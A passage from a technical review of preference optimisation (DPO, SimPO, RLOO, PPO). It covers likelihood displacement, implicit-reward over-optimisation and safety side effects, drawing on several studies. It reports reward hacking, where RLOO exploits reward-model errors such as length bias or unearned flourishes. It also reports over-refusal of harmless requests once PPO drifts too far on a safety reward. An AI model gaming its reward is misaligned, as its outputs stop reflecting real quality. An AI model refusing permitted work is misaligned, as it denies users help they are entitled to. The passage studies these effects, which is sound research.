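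*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses that have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Training uses one pair, in which the second response is preferred to the first. The third response never appears in training, but its probability can still rise. To see how, suppose the responses are the single words "Never", "No" and "Yes". A language model scores each word by multiplying a vector for the word by a vector for the context, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. For simplicity, let each word's vector be a single number, with $-2$ for "Never" and $-1$ for "No". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the number for "No" minus the number for "Never", which is $-1-(-2)=+1$.

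| Word | Word vector | Probability before | After a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 40% | 6% |
| No (preferred) | −1 | 30% | 11% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | +1 | 30% | 83% |

No was less likely than Never and is now twice as likely, so the loss has fallen, but most of the probability has gone to Yes, the opposite answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the pair's sigmoid weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.475, so training continues to update the model in the same direction. If each word had its own parameter, the same change in the odds would give 23% for Never, 48% for No and 29% for Yes. The larger shift to Yes comes from parameters that all three words share, as in the example from Song and colleagues. RLOO would sample Yes and lower its probability if the scorer gave it a low score.

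Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They fine-tuned each model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of words. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Pair | Preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
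| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | yes |

The last case is harmless because the probability went to another spelling of the same answer. Researchers had previously attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. But it appeared in this experiment, which used one prompt and one-word answers, and it also appeared in base models without SFT.

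For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure how similar two responses are inside the model. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Their score, called CHES, is

$$H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

DPO training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores lowered the winners' probability more in higher-scoring groups and raised it in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner.

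### When training for refusals reduces them

Displacement can undo the safety training a model already has. Razin and colleagues tried to train the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request. The researchers labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

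In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal because it was slightly worse than another, as with "Never" and "No". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

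The models wrote these pairs themselves, so collecting on-policy pairs once, before training, does not prevent the damage. In *More is Less*, DPO on a model's own responses gave the best resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that the damage here came from the similarity between paired responses rather than who wrote them.

### Is a falling probability a sign of harm?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three linked problems with DPO: a drastic drop in the loser's probability, degradation into merely suppressing losers, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. Their argument starts from the loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities:

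$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_l)}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_w)}=-\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

If the winner is 1,000 times as likely as the loser, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the loser's probability is 1,000 times as large as with respect to the winner's. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a weight change that shifts both log-probabilities equally moves the loser's probability 1,000 times less. The two factors cancel, so DPO's gradient gives both log-probabilities the same weight. Yan and colleagues conclude from the derivatives that training increasingly concentrates on the loser, but in their appendix they find that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. Shared parameters explain displacement, but the unequal derivatives don't.

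In a toy network with four prompts and ten responses, trained for 500 passes, the probabilities of the preferred responses rose at first and later fell, while responses outside the training pairs became more likely. The effect was mildest when both responses in a pair started with a high probability, as on-policy responses do.

Their experiments with real models give less reason to treat a fall in the preferred response's probability as a warning sign. They trained Baichuan2 models on maths problems with four kinds of response pairs, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model, which earned full marks on 6.0% of problems before training. Its "on-policy" responses came from the 33-billion-parameter version, which the researchers considered similar enough to the smaller model.

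| Winner | Loser | Change in winner's log-probability per token | Change in loser's | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | On-policy | −0.05 | −0.06 | 7.9% |
| Textbook solution | On-policy | +0.05 | −0.31 | 4.8% |
| On-policy | From Qwen 7B | +0.07 | −0.17 | 4.3% |
| Textbook solution | From Qwen 7B | +0.09 | −0.12 | 3.2% |

The winner's probability fell only in the first run, which was also the only run that improved the model. Yan and colleagues attribute this improvement to the small drop in the loser's probability. The other three runs don't fit this explanation, because the one where the loser's probability fell most scored best of the three.

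Displacement is often harmless, perhaps partly because it affects few tokens. When Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in each response was typically about 10. One such drop can make the whole response much less likely while the rest of the text stays about as likely as before.

### Keeping probability within the pair

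Im and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages probability from leaving the two responses. With $\bar\pi(y)=\pi(y)^{1/|y|}$, the typical probability of one token in a response, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

In the three-word example, the penalty is zero as long as Never and No together keep their original 70%. After the step in the table they have only 17%, and the penalty is about $2\lambda$. Im and colleagues call this normalising the implicit rewards. They acknowledge that the model's own probabilities always sum to 1. In practice, therefore, the penalty controls how much of that total the pair keeps.

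They trained three models on UltraFeedback with and without the penalty. N-DPO, the new version of DPO, also divides by length, but in a separate test the penalty helped beyond that. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (%) and the average change from the starting model on seven knowledge and reasoning tests (percentage points).

| Model and measure | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
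|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 23.7 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| Mistral 7B, other tests | −2.8 | −1.0 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 21.7 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B, win rate | 9.0 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 7B, other tests | −1.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

The penalty improved DPO on both measures with all three models, but it didn't improve SimPO on both with any of them. An imitation term, the more common remedy, cut Llama's win rate to 4.1%, below the 18.8% it had before training. Many models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so imitating the winners may have meant copying weaker writing.

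DPO pushes the winner's score up less as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grows, even if the gap grows only because the loser's score is falling faster than the winner's. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) changes the loss so that the strength of this push depends only on the winner's score, and a fall in the loser's score doesn't weaken it.

### What carries over to SimPO

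Likelihood displacement doesn't depend on the reference model, so SimPO has the problem too. The reference model's probabilities are constants in DPO's loss, so they affect how long DPO pushes the context vector but not the direction. In the three-word example, every response is one token long, so length normalisation has no effect and SimPO moves the context vector in the same direction as DPO. Im and colleagues observed displacement with both methods. Razin and colleagues ran their refusal experiments with DPO and IPO, not SimPO, so the size of the effect on SimPO's refusals is unknown.

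SimPO's loss also allows more drift, since its weights shrink more slowly than DPO's in the earlier worked example, but well-tuned SimPO runs don't necessarily drift further. In the study by Ahrabian and colleagues, the best SimPO run had a lower KL divergence than the best DPO run. Length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model, had the lowest of the three, 26% below DPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend length-normalised DPO over SimPO where drift could damage a model's other skills, such as the maths ability that SimPO lost at its highest learning rate.

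Length normalisation removes one reason for SimPO to favour long responses, but the AlpacaEval results showed that it doesn't guarantee short ones. Meng and colleagues compared implicit rewards across training pairs with different length gaps. With normalisation, the winner's reward was higher on average whether it was the longer or the shorter response. Without it, a winner shorter than its loser tended to get the lower reward, so the model had learned a bias towards length. In the Ahrabian study, adding length normalisation to DPO shortened its responses by about 16%, roughly two thirds of SimPO's reduction.

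### How RLOO over-optimises a reward model

RLOO can exploit reward model errors that don't appear in any stored pair, because each new batch can include more of the responses that the reward model overrates. This feedback loop weakens only once those responses no longer score much higher than the others in their group. The loop helps explain why RLOO fell behind DPO when Sun and colleagues trained it with a learned reward model.

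The KL penalty limits how common such responses can become. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses contain a flourish that adds 0.5 to the reward without making the response better. The optimal-policy formula multiplies the odds of such responses by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, so their share rises to 60% at $\beta=0.1$ but only to 2.7% at $\beta=0.5$. A stronger penalty would limit a real improvement worth 0.5 just as much, because the penalty depends on distance from the reference model, not on quality.

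A length penalty targets a reward model's bias toward longer responses. If the reward model adds 0.1 too much for every 100 extra tokens, subtracting 0.001 per token from the reward cancels the bias. A larger penalty would discourage useful detail. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes ODIN, which instead trains a reward model with two outputs to separate the effect of length from quality. The paper also stresses that reward hacking can take many forms besides length, which a length penalty does not address.

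*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how normalising rewards can affect response length. Its policy-gradient method learns from a preference model that scores responses on several dimensions, and it normalises each dimension separately so that none dominates. When the researchers normalised them all together, responses grew by 400 to 500 tokens on average and the length-controlled win rate fell by about 4 points. The method also has a controller that limits drift, which began earlier with the smaller, less accurate of the two preference models tested. With the larger model, the controller made almost no difference in the first pass over the data, but by the third pass it mattered with both, so a short test run can miss the problem.

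### Over-optimisation without new responses

DPO and SimPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can still over-optimise their implicit rewards. The model then gets better at separating the preferred response from the rejected one in each stored pair, while its own responses get worse. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, performance peaked and then declined in both offline and online runs.

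Limited data make this possible. If a kind of response should win half its comparisons but appears in only three pairs, it has a one in eight chance of winning all three. The model may then learn to favour it, and no new sample will correct the mistake. *Sail into the Headwind* also attributes reward hacking in offline preference optimisation to data that cover only some of the possible responses.

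Yan and colleagues saw signs of overfitting on MATH. In the second pass, their DPO model ranked 100% of the training pairs correctly and its loss was close to zero. On a separate dataset of helpful and harmless chat, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fluctuated during training, while the accuracy of a reward model trained on the same data rose more steadily.

Offline training can also degrade a model more slowly. In the summarisation experiment described earlier, DPO fell much less from its peak than Dr. GRPO did with a learned reward model, though the experiment covered only one small model on one task.

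### Length, diversity and safety in one evaluation

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) compared several side effects of DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO, but did not include SimPO or RLOO. They trained the same SFT version of the 2023 LLaMA 7B with each method, using general instructions and pairs about safety. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses against reference answers.

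The table gives results in per cent on two test sets unlike the training data, one of ordinary requests and one of harmful requests. The scores for factuality, conciseness and proactivity (offering a constructive alternative when refusing) are the shares of responses at least as good as the reference on each quality.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | PPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 53.6 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
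| Factuality | 60.5 | 66.2 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Conciseness | 48.7 | 25.6 | 56.1 | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Proactivity | 9.9 | 63.2 | 46.1 | 36.8 | 22.7 |
| Harmful requests answered | 58.1 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 28.6 | 41.6 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

DPO made responses much wordier, while PPO kept them concise. Janiak and colleagues link DPO's wordiness to its high proactivity, since a longer refusal has room for advice. However, conciseness is the least reliable measure, because human annotators agreed with the judge on only 63% of cases, compared with 98% for safety.

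The combined diversity scores differ little, but a measure that compares the meanings of 16 responses to the same prompt shows that DPO's responses were 2% to 11% less diverse than the SFT model's on all four test sets. PPO's responses were more diverse than the SFT model's on two test sets and less diverse on the other two, so the results don't show that on-policy training always reduces variety.

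The large safety gains over SFT come partly from the data, because the SFT model had seen no safety examples. Whether DPO or PPO is safer depends on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, the DPO model answered 2.4% and the PPO model 2.0%. DPO's strong result also didn't carry over to Qwen2, where the DPO model answered about 42% of harmful requests on both sets, compared with 16% to 17% for KTO. The researchers did not run PPO on Qwen2.

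PPO had a different safety problem, in that refusals of harmless requests rose steeply once the KL divergence passed 6. Janiak and colleagues had to tune the KL penalty to keep it below that level. Training too far on a safety reward can teach a policy to refuse too much, and this could plausibly happen with RLOO too, since it also samples responses and maximises their scores.

None of these studies compares the safety effects of DPO with those of RLOO or GRPO starting from the same model. Reflection AI's reward for admitting ignorance shows that on-policy training can target honesty directly, but not whether DPO would do better or worse. The closest comparison on honesty is Gupta and Gupta's test of whether a model follows evidence in the prompt. DPO gained more than GRPO, but most of the GRPO rewards didn't target that behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of which method makes a model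 more honest.
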